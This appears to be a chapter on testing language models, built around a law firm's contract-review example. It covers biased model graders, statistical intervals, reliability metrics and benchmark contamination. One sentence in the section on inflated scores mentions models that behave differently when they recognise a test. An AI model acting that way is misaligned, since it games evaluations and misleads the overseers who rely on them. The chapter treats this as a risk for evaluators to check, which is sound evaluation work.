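TASTE is a hard case because nobody can quickly find out which research proposal would have led to better work. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals. Four researchers scored each set of three from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was 53 per cent before the discussion, barely above chance, and 68 per cent afterwards for judgements in which they reported strong confidence.

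The researchers measured agreement with the other pair, who had held a separate discussion, so politeness between people who had just talked to each other cannot explain the increase. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. The law firm's lawyers should therefore also talk through their disagreements before a third lawyer decides.

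Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimated human agreement to 77 per cent. That figure applies only to fairly clear cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

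A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance, because the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and the model did little reasoning and had no web search. With more effort, the models might score higher, but the researchers might also change their minds, which would change the benchmark's answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol also solved most of the corrected physics problems, so its result here suggests that general ability is not enough reason to choose a model as a grader. A model that can solve a tax problem may still judge poorly which of two letters of advice a partner would rather send.

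### Biases in model graders

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) lists three common biases in model graders. The graders tend to choose the first of two answers, give longer answers higher marks whatever their quality, and favour answers from their own model family.

A tester can deal with order bias by running each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and recording a tie if the winner changes.

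Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may contain more substance. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 for shorter and longer reports on ProfBench. Cutting the length by 31 per cent lowered its score by 3.0 points, and adding 32 per cent raised it by 1.1. These effects are small, perhaps because a yes-or-no criterion leaves little room for a general impression. Length was also a poor guide to scores across models. GPT-5-nano wrote more than twice as much as OpenAI's o3 but scored 11 points lower. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length.

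GDPval shows evidence of family bias. Its model grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with the human experts less often when it marked work by OpenAI's stronger models. ProfBench measures the bias directly by calculating how far a grader's marks were above or below the experts' for each of three models. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning marked OpenAI's o3 almost exactly as the experts did, but it marked both Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 about 5 points lower than they did. That difference would be enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. The bias doesn't always favour the grader's own family, however. GPT-4.1-nano, also from OpenAI, marked o3 14.5 points lower than the experts did and Grok 4 less than 1 point lower.

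A benchmark can also favour the model that wrote its rubric. Wang and colleagues criticise another benchmark, DeepResearch-Bench, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both its criteria and its reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then earned more than 97 per cent of the available marks on every scale.

Apartsin and Aperstein recommend a panel of graders from different makers, none of whom made the model under test. Some of their graders overrated long answers and others underrated them, so averaging their scores largely cancelled this bias. Adding more graders did not always help, and weak ones could make the panel less reliable. On science questions with known answers, the panel's scores correlated with correctness at 0.86.

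The method also gives less weight to graders that disagree with the rest, which is useful when one is broken. But agreement doesn't reveal errors that all the graders share. If none of them recognises a change-of-control clause that lacks the usual phrase, they will all agree on the wrong grade. The law firm can avoid much of this risk by giving the grader the lawyers' answer key, so it only has to compare two lists.

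### A second system that nobody can inspect

A firm that uses one closed model to grade another depends on two systems it cannot inspect. The grader's maker can also change it without notice, so a rise in the score might come from more lenient grading. This is a serious objection to relying on an unchecked grader.

The firm needs to know how often the grader makes mistakes, but it doesn't need to understand how the grader works. Lawyers can estimate the error rate by marking a random sample of the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the grader's. The grader only has to mark a few hundred answers that the firm already has, and a lawyer can look at any of them. Checking a sample wouldn't be enough for the model under test, which has to handle new contracts for years.

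The law firm should check the grader only on answers that the firm did not use to adjust the grader's instructions, since reused answers can make the grader look better than it is. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic graders that learn from human scores. One training set contained 68 per cent of the samples in another collection's test set, nearly all with identical human scores. One grader did better on the repeated samples because of this overlap, but no better on the rest.

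The firm also has to repeat the check when it changes the grader or the model under test, because a new model may make errors that are harder to spot. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, by an amount that varied with the type of criterion. Subtracting a fixed number of points would therefore not make the two graders' scores comparable.

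An open-weight grader avoids some of these problems, since the firm can keep an unchanging copy on its own computers. It can also grade as well as a closed one. On ProfBench, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed grader, on a combined measure of accuracy and bias. Grading the test set cost $0.70 with gpt-oss-120b and $41.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Correcting the grader's score

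Suppose the firm's lawyers have marked a separate batch of answers by hand, and the grader passed 98 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones. It then marks the main test and passes 277 of the 300 answers, or 92.3 per cent. If *t* is the true share of good answers, the share that the grader passes should be:

0.98*t* + 0.40(1 − *t*) = 0.923

The grader fails 60 per cent of bad answers, so another way to write the solution is:

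*t* = (0.923 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.523 / 0.58 ≈ 0.90

This agrees with the lawyers' own count of 270. The grader passed about 12 of the 30 bad answers and failed about 5 good ones. These errors partly cancel, so the uncorrected score is only 2 points too high. But a firm that trusted that score would believe the model had made about 23 errors instead of 30, and wouldn't know that about 12 of the real errors were among the answers that passed.

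The grader also understates the differences between models. A competing model with a true rate of 80 per cent would score about 86 per cent, so a real gap of 10 points would appear as about 6.

The correction is only as accurate as the two rates it uses, and the rate for bad answers is hard to measure. If the lawyers mark 100 random answers, only about 10 will be bad, so the figure of 40 per cent might come from 4 answers out of 10. The corrected score is 93 per cent if the grader actually passes 20 per cent of bad answers, but 85 per cent if it passes 60 per cent. The correction can also give a result above 100 per cent, which means at least one of the rates is wrong for these answers or chance has distorted the count.

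Checking the grader's marks on the main test is safer than collecting more bad answers by running a weaker model on the tuning contracts, because the weaker model's errors may be cruder and easier for the grader to catch. The lawyers mark all 23 answers that the grader failed and a random 100 of the 277 that it passed. They should find about 4 bad answers in that 100, which suggests about 12 in all 277. This takes 123 markings instead of 300, and the firm doesn't have to assume that the grader makes the same errors on different batches of answers.

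## Working out how reliable the model is

Even if the lawyers make no marking errors, 270 out of 300 is the result from one sample of contracts. Another 300 from the same files might have given 264 or 277. The firm therefore has to work out how far the model's true rate could be from 90 per cent.

### The margin around 90 per cent

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or 1.7 percentage points. About 95 per cent of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the firm can report a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 87 to 93 per cent. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many contracts.

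The firm's claim is about missed clauses, though, so only the 200 contracts that contain a clause can test it. Suppose 12 of the 30 wrong answers leave out a clause and the other 18 list a real clause of some other kind. The model then missed a clause in 6 per cent of the 200, with an interval of about 3 to 10 per cent, so the firm can't say whether the true rate is above or below 5 per cent.

To support the claim, the model would need to make four misses or fewer. A model with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would make four or fewer in only 2.6 per cent of tests, but five or fewer in 6.2 per cent. Even a model with a true miss rate of 2 per cent would meet this standard only 63 per cent of the time, so a firm that wants a clear answer should plan for more than 200 such contracts from the start.

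These figures treat the contracts as independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose last year's 6,000 contracts came from 30 purchases of about 200 contracts each, so that the test contains about ten from each purchase. Contracts from one purchase often share a template and a scanner, and a model that misreads one of them is more likely to misread the others. If results within a purchase have a correlation *ρ* of 0.2 and there are *m* contracts from each, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

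1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The 300 contracts then carry as much information as 107 independent ones (300/2.8). The standard error rises to 2.9 points and the interval widens to about 84 to 96 per cent.

The narrower interval is right for last year's 6,000 contracts, because the firm drew its sample at random from all of them. The wider one applies to next year's purchases, which will bring their own templates and scanners. For estimating reliability on those, sampling more purchases helps more than sampling more contracts from each. Five contracts from each of 60 purchases would be as informative as 167 independent contracts. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) credits a report by Miller at Anthropic with bringing this kind of correction to language-model tests.

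*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) shows a similar problem in records of self-driving cars on California's roads. Between December 2017 and November 2019, the rate at which Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Once the researchers allowed for this, the standard error rose to 1.6 points and they could no longer tell the trend from no change.

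### When a failure never appears

None of the 300 answers quotes a clause that doesn't exist, but that isn't enough to tell clients that the model never invents clauses. If it did so in 1 per cent of contracts, there would still be a 4.9 per cent chance of seeing no invented clauses in 300 (0.99³⁰⁰), so a true rate of 1 per cent is only just compatible with the result.

The general version is the rule of three. After *n* independent cases without a failure, the upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 2.996/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

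Whether the firm can check 3,000 answers depends on how it detects the failure. Each answer quotes the clause, so a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the contract, and it can do this for 3,000 answers in minutes. The firm can detect a missed clause only if lawyers have read the contract. If two lawyers each spent half an hour on every contract, 3,000 contracts would take 3,000 hours.

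### Comparing two models

Suppose a rival model gets 261 of the same 300 contracts right, nine fewer than the firm's model. Both models are right on 246 contracts and both are wrong on 15, so these contracts don't help show which model is more reliable. Of the other 39, only the firm's model is right on 24 and only the rival is right on 15.

If the models were equally good, each of the 39 contracts on which their results differed would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 15 would then happen about 20 per cent of the time, so the firm hasn't shown that the rival is worse. Comparing the models contract by contract gives the 3-point difference a standard error of 2.1 points, rather than the 2.6 points it would have if each model had read a different 300 contracts. Even so, the same pattern would have to hold over about 650 contracts before chance became an unlikely explanation.

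Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report this kind of near-tie in *FrontierMat*. On 330 problems from materials research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7 per cent, with an interval of 48.9 to 58.4, and GPT-6 Sol scored 51.4 per cent. They treat the difference as unresolved. Yet when they redrew the set of problems at random 10,000 times, Astra came first among five models in 97 per cent of the draws. A difference that isn't significant can still be evidence that one model is better, so a buyer with no other reason to choose should take Astra. The law firm's own model is likewise the better choice, but the evidence is weak enough for price or confidentiality to decide the matter.

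### Running the same contracts again

So far the firm has sent each contract once. Imagine two models that are each right on 90 per cent of contracts in any one run. A steady model always fails on the same tenth of them. An erratic model has a 10 per cent chance of failing on every contract, independently each time. Over five runs they look very different:

| | Right in an average run | Right in all five runs | Right at least once |
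|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic model | 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

Neither pattern is always better. The lawyers can study the steady model's failures, perhaps find that they all involve definitions, and read the definitions themselves. Asking it again is useless. With the erratic model nobody can say where the next error will be, but the firm could run every contract twice and merge the lists, since a clause missed once will usually appear the second time. (It would then have to test that procedure too, because merging also collects more false entries.)

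Real models differ in the same way. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6 per cent of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4 per cent. Opus succeeded at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36, but Astra succeeded in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus on only 9. A customer who can check several attempts and keep the best should prefer Opus, but one who gets a single attempt may prefer Astra despite its lower average.

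An average score can hide nearly all the variation between repeat runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeat runs of 50 tasks. The share of tasks whose score varied ranged from 18 per cent for one model to 46 per cent for another, but the averages hardly changed because some scores rose and others fell.

### These contracts and contracts like them

Repeated runs also affect the confidence interval, but only in some cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's long-run accuracy on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the wider pool of questions.

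The steady and erratic models show why this matters. Let *B* be the variance that comes from some contracts being harder than others, and *W* the variance that comes from the model's own randomness on a given contract. With *n* contracts and *K* runs of each, the standard errors are:

- for generalized accuracy, √(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*))
- for benchmark accuracy, √(*W*/(*nK*))

In both models, *B* and *W* add up to 0.09. All of the steady model's variance is in *B*, so its standard error for new contracts is 1.7 points after five runs, the same as after one. Its accuracy on the benchmark itself is certain. All of the erratic model's variance is in *W*, so five runs cut its standard error to 0.8 points, both for the benchmark and for new contracts. A firm that has money for 1,500 requests and wants to predict next year's work should normally spend it on more contracts rather than repeated runs,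 if it can afford to have lawyers read them.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that the usual formula, which gave the 1.7 points above, is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a particular set of questions even when it is unclear which would do better on similar ones.

Keller and colleagues also try a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and that the difficulties are a sample from a bell-shaped distribution. In their tests this gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires extra assumptions that the evaluator has to check. The method also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions,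 these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. A lawyer's list of "hard" contracts may be no better a guide to where a model will fail.

The method can also split the variance into *B*, which reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and *W*, which reflects how much results vary on the same question. NIST gives the example of two puzzle sets, one on logic and one on table reading, on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. The table puzzles differed more in difficulty than the logic puzzles, but the models' results on each question were more consistent.

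### Twelve measures of reliability

Consistency is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) derives four dimensions of reliability from a survey of safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and uses twelve metrics to measure them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | How to calculate it |
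|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits that would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
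| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats or tool names |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
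| | Brier | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst breach, among tasks with a breach |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability (using only the Brier measure) and robustness. Safety is scored separately as 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm), which is one minus the product of the chance of a breach and its typical severity. The researchers keep safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99 times and does something catastrophic the hundredth time would still have a good average.

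The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the maker allowed it. The researchers also used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

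Their main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some did much worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

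In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent with 27.6 per cent accuracy scores 0.76 for reliability, higher than the 0.73 scored by an agent with 52.8 per cent accuracy.

### How well the finding holds up

Some of the contrast comes from how the scores work. Robustness is between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, even the weak ones, so a third of the overall score has almost no room to rise. Outcome consistency is also high for agents that almost always fail, because their results are predictable. The agent with 16.7 per cent accuracy scores 0.80 and ranks fifth of the 15. The four agents above it are the four most accurate, which suggests that consistency does improve once accuracy is high. This is hard to see in an average across all 15.

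The consistency measure also depends on the number of runs, so scores from tests with different numbers of runs are not comparable. By its formula, the erratic model with a 90 per cent chance of success on every task would score 0.64 with unlimited runs, but about 0.71 on average with five. An agent that tossed a coin would score 0 with unlimited runs, but about 0.2 on average with five.

An earlier version of the formula had a worse fault, which Princeton University has since corrected. It scored a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The lower consistency scores in early accounts of the work, from 30 to 75 per cent, predate the correction, which did not change the main conclusion.

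Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is distinct from ability, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfect model would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect. In an accompanying essay, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that their choice of measures is partly subjective, and that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. They reject a straight-line projection of their early results, which would reach perfect reliability in three years, because they expect the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as the step from 90 to 99.

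The newest models in their study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, fit the pattern. On GAIA, these two were no more reliable than their predecessors. But both are now at least a generation old, and other evidence is mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five times per task with much larger computing budgets than usual. With these budgets, newer releases solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested five OpenAI agents on reproducing published research and found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Of the two leading models on ExpertCrowd-SWE, however, the one with the higher average score was less consistent.

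A better model may not be more consistent, so a buyer has to measure consistency, using more than one number. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared how much coding agents' step counts, commands and finished code varied between runs. Variation in step count correlated only weakly with variation in commands (0.14) and not at all with variation in the code.

The law firm needs only a few of the twelve measures, mainly outcome consistency and, if lawyers will write their own requests, prompt robustness. The order in which the model works through a contract doesn't matter to the firm.

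### Asking the model how sure it is

The firm would save a lot of reading if the model could identify its doubtful lists. The firm could ask for a confidence figure from 0 to 100 with each list and have lawyers read in full only the contracts with low figures.

The usefulness of a model's reported confidence depends on both calibration and discrimination. A model that reports 90 per cent confidence on every contract and gets 270 of 300 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30 errors. That requires discrimination, meaning lower confidence on the wrong answers than on the right ones. The Brier measure combines both qualities, but it can be a poor guide when most answers are right. The model that always reports 90 per cent scores 0.91 on it, only slightly more than the 0.90 scored by a model that always reports 100 per cent.

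Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. On the Princeton University tracker, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate of the 15 agents is among those that scored 0.54. Confidence can also be far too low. The agents in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* succeeded in 93 per cent of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1 per cent. A firm that sent every answer with confidence below 80 per cent to a lawyer would have saved almost nothing by using these agents.

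Errors in the answer key also distort these figures, as Princeton University researchers told NIST. If the key is wrong, a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

The firm can use the results it already has to test whether the model's stated confidence helps find omissions. It ranks the 300 answers by stated confidence and looks at the lowest 60. Picking 60 at random would catch two or three of the 12 omissions, so if the lowest 60 contain nine or ten, the confidence figure is useful. The firm could also look for disagreement between two runs of the same contract, though this can't reveal errors that the model repeats every time.

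### Rates too low to measure

A client cares less about the failure rate per contract than about whether anything went wrong in its own purchase. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure. The tasks have to follow an operational profile, the mix of work that users actually bring. If each task fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

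A typical purchase in the example has 200 contracts, about 133 of which contain a clause. If the model misses 1 per cent of these, it has only a 26 per cent chance of missing none in a purchase. At the 6 per cent miss rate the firm measured, that chance is far below 1 in 1,000. If the misses were concentrated in a few purchases, more of the others would have none, but most clients would still receive an incomplete list if the firm relied on the model alone.

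This older definition of reliability depends on a clear description of what counts as failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say AI agents in general don't yet have these, so the researchers measure behaviour instead. The law firm has all three because it wrote them into its claim.

A firm that wanted almost every purchase to be clean would need a miss rate of perhaps 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli, then at NASA, described the same difficulty with flight-control software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a typical requirement for such software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so a single copy on test would run for more than a million years before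 its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years to produce a failure.

Butler and Finelli also considered a possible shortcut, in which programmers find and fix bugs one at a time and a statistical model extrapolates the program's reliability as the bugs get rarer. They applied this to six programs from an earlier experiment. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

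Butler and Finelli allow one exception. The expected time to the first failure in testing is the time per test divided by the failure probability per test, so a system that receives work slowly but can process tests quickly is much easier to check. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. Contract review looks like such a system, since the model can read in a few hours what the firm receives in a year. But they also point out that someone has to decide whether each output is right, which takes an hour of lawyers' time per contract in the firm's case. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 contracts that contain a clause the model should find, without a single miss. Checking them would take about 17 lawyers a year.

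Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a long clean record lets anyone predict. Put in terms of contracts, their argument runs as follows:

1. Before the test, the firm treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible.
2. It then sees *n* cases without a failure, which makes low rates more plausible than high ones.
3. Averaged over all the rates that remain plausible, the chance that the next *m* cases are also clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

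If the model gives 300 answers without inventing a clause, the chance that it will invent none in the next 300 is about one half. To be 99 per cent confident that it will invent none in a year of 6,000 contracts, the firm would need about 594,000 tests without an invented clause.

The result depends on the starting assumption, and a tester with good reason to expect a low failure rate could choose a more favourable one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allow for this by starting from a range of prior opinions and reporting the range of conclusions they lead to. Littlewood and Strigini objected that for extremely low rates the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior opinion, because any feasible test adds so little evidence. This objection is especially strong for a closed model, because its buyer can't examine the design and so has very little on which to base a favourable opinion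 before testing.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

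Most professional uses of language models don't need such high reliability. A test with a few hundred cases can establish a failure rate of 1 in 20 or 1 in 100, which may be enough for first readings, drafts and searches that a person checks afterwards. The limit on what testing can show matters when nobody checks the output and a single error can do serious harm, as when a hospital lets a model approve drug doses or a bank lets one release payments. In their essay, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before reliability stops being an issue. By the rule of three, showing the lower figure takes 3,000 cases without an error, and showing the higher one takes 300,000. A hospital that checks a million prescriptions a year might collect 300,000 cases, but it would also need a dependable way to mark them, and it should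 still expect about ten errors a year at 99.999 per cent accuracy.

### When next year's contracts are different

Every calculation above assumes that future contracts are drawn from the same pool as the sample. The intervals account only for chance differences between the sample and that pool.

Suppose that one in ten of next year's contracts comes from a new client whose template the model reads badly, so that it gets half of them wrong. Even if it still gets 90 per cent of the rest right, its overall accuracy will be 86 per cent (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50). That is below the interval of 87 to 93 per cent, even though the firm calculated the interval correctly. A larger test of the old work would have made the firm more confident of a figure that no longer applied. With 30,000 contracts, the interval would have been 89.7 to 90.3 per cent.

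The wider interval that allows for clustering would have included 86 per cent, because it covers ordinary differences between purchases. It doesn't cover a kind of contract that none of the 30 purchases contained, or a new version of the model. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and documented evidence, and the evidence counts only while the conditions stay materially the same.

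The firm can watch for such changes by recording the type, source and language of each live contract and comparing the mix with that of the test contracts. When a new kind of contract arrives, lawyers should read those contracts in full and use them as a small test. If the model finds every clause in 59 independent contracts that contain one, the firm can claim a miss rate below 5 per cent for that kind too, because a model that misses 5 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 59.

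## Checking whether the score is inflated

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which contracts were chosen, but not for training data that included the answers. A score can also mislead if the developer trained or selected the model for that test, if a flaw in the test awards marks for work the model didn't do, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Test questions in the training data

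Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can let a model reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. The direct check would be to search the training data for the questions, but makers of closed models keep that data private. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders can't assume the data includes even a popular public source, because the maker may have excluded it for licensing reasons.

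The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved questions and an unsolved one, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their correct answers, and once copied a spelling mistake. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

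The researchers then marked every reproduced question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | Reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the correction, ERNIE drops from first place to last. The correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some memorised questions anyway, but it also misses any leaked question that the model didn't write out. The method rarely works on a closed model, because customers normally get only the finished assistant, which stops after its answer.

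An outsider can still compare a model's scores on questions it may have seen with its scores on questions it can't have seen. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, an established programming test, and zero on the newly written tasks of DeepSWE. Memorisation could explain the gap, but the new tasks are also harder, so a weak model could score zero on them without having memorised anything.

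Altering the original tasks keeps the difficulty more similar. A benchmark called MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 per cent on the original tasks to 68.0 per cent on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. A tester would want to know how much harder skilled programmers find the altered tasks before attributing the whole drop to familiarity with the originals.

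Wu and colleagues developed a check that needs only a model's text output. It works on tasks that ask a model to repair a bug in public software, and it has two steps:

1. They give the model the beginning of a distinctive piece of code that recurs in the project and check whether it can supply the exact continuation. A model that had never seen the project might manage this 10 per cent of the time. If it succeeds 12 times out of 50, luck is an unlikely explanation (about 3 in 1,000), so the project was probably in the training data.
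2. They look in the project's public history to see whether the correct repair was still in the code when the model's training data ended. If it was, they count the task as contaminated.

In tests on three open models with known training data, the method separated contaminated tasks from clean ones with an AUC of around 0.9. This means that it would rate a randomly chosen contaminated task as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 90 per cent of the time.

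They then applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 bug repairs. The leading entry had solved 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8 per cent), but only 130 of the 174 that seemed clean (74.7 per cent). The ten leading entries lost between 5 and 12 per cent of their scores when only these 174 tasks were counted. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, they lost at least 20 per cent. At most 25 of those tasks were left, however, so two or three answers could account for much of the difference. For the best entry with each model, the overall loss shrank from 42.5 per cent for a model released in 2023 to 5.2 per cent for one from 2025.

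So memorisation seems to explain only a small part of recent models' scores on this test, but it can still determine the ranking when the leaders are a few points apart. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### Public scores against secret ones

In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compare public tests with secret ones. Their system, ArxivRoll, builds a new test every six months from recent research papers. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps, or choose the passage that comes next. The researchers use each test once, then publish it.

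For a public test and a secret one in the same field, with scores *P* and *S*, the core of their measure of inflation is

2(*P* − *S*)/(*P* + *S*)

Equal scores give zero, while scores of 80 per cent on the public test and 40 per cent on the secret one give 0.67. But a harder secret test produces the same gap as contamination.

The limits on answer length and format probably explain some of ArxivRoll's low scores on its secret tests. The sentence-ordering task offers four choices, so guessing would earn about 25 per cent. Qwen3-14B scored 4.7 per cent on the computer science papers, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31.0. ArxivRoll limited answers to 50 tokens and required an exact match, so the larger model probably ran out of tokens or answered in the wrong format. ArxivRoll also tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Using each test once is a good idea, but these figures are poor evidence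 of how much contamination inflates scores.

Testers can avoid contamination by using questions that no model maker could have trained on. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a benchmark whose creator kept the annual reports, questions and answers off the public web until the benchmark's release. It also compared models whose training data ended at different dates, because a leak would help only models trained after it happened.

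### Training for the test and choosing the best result

A maker can raise a score without using the test's own questions by writing practice questions in the same style, training the model on the expected answer format, or guessing what the marker rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing". Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning brought a Llama model with only 13 billion weights to about GPT-4's level on MMLU, an exam-style test of academic subjects.

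The outward sign of this is a high score that doesn't carry over to altered tasks or to other tests of the same skill. This explanation fits the MaxxBench drops as well as contamination does. To tell the two apart, a tester can check whether the model produces details it could have got only from the test.

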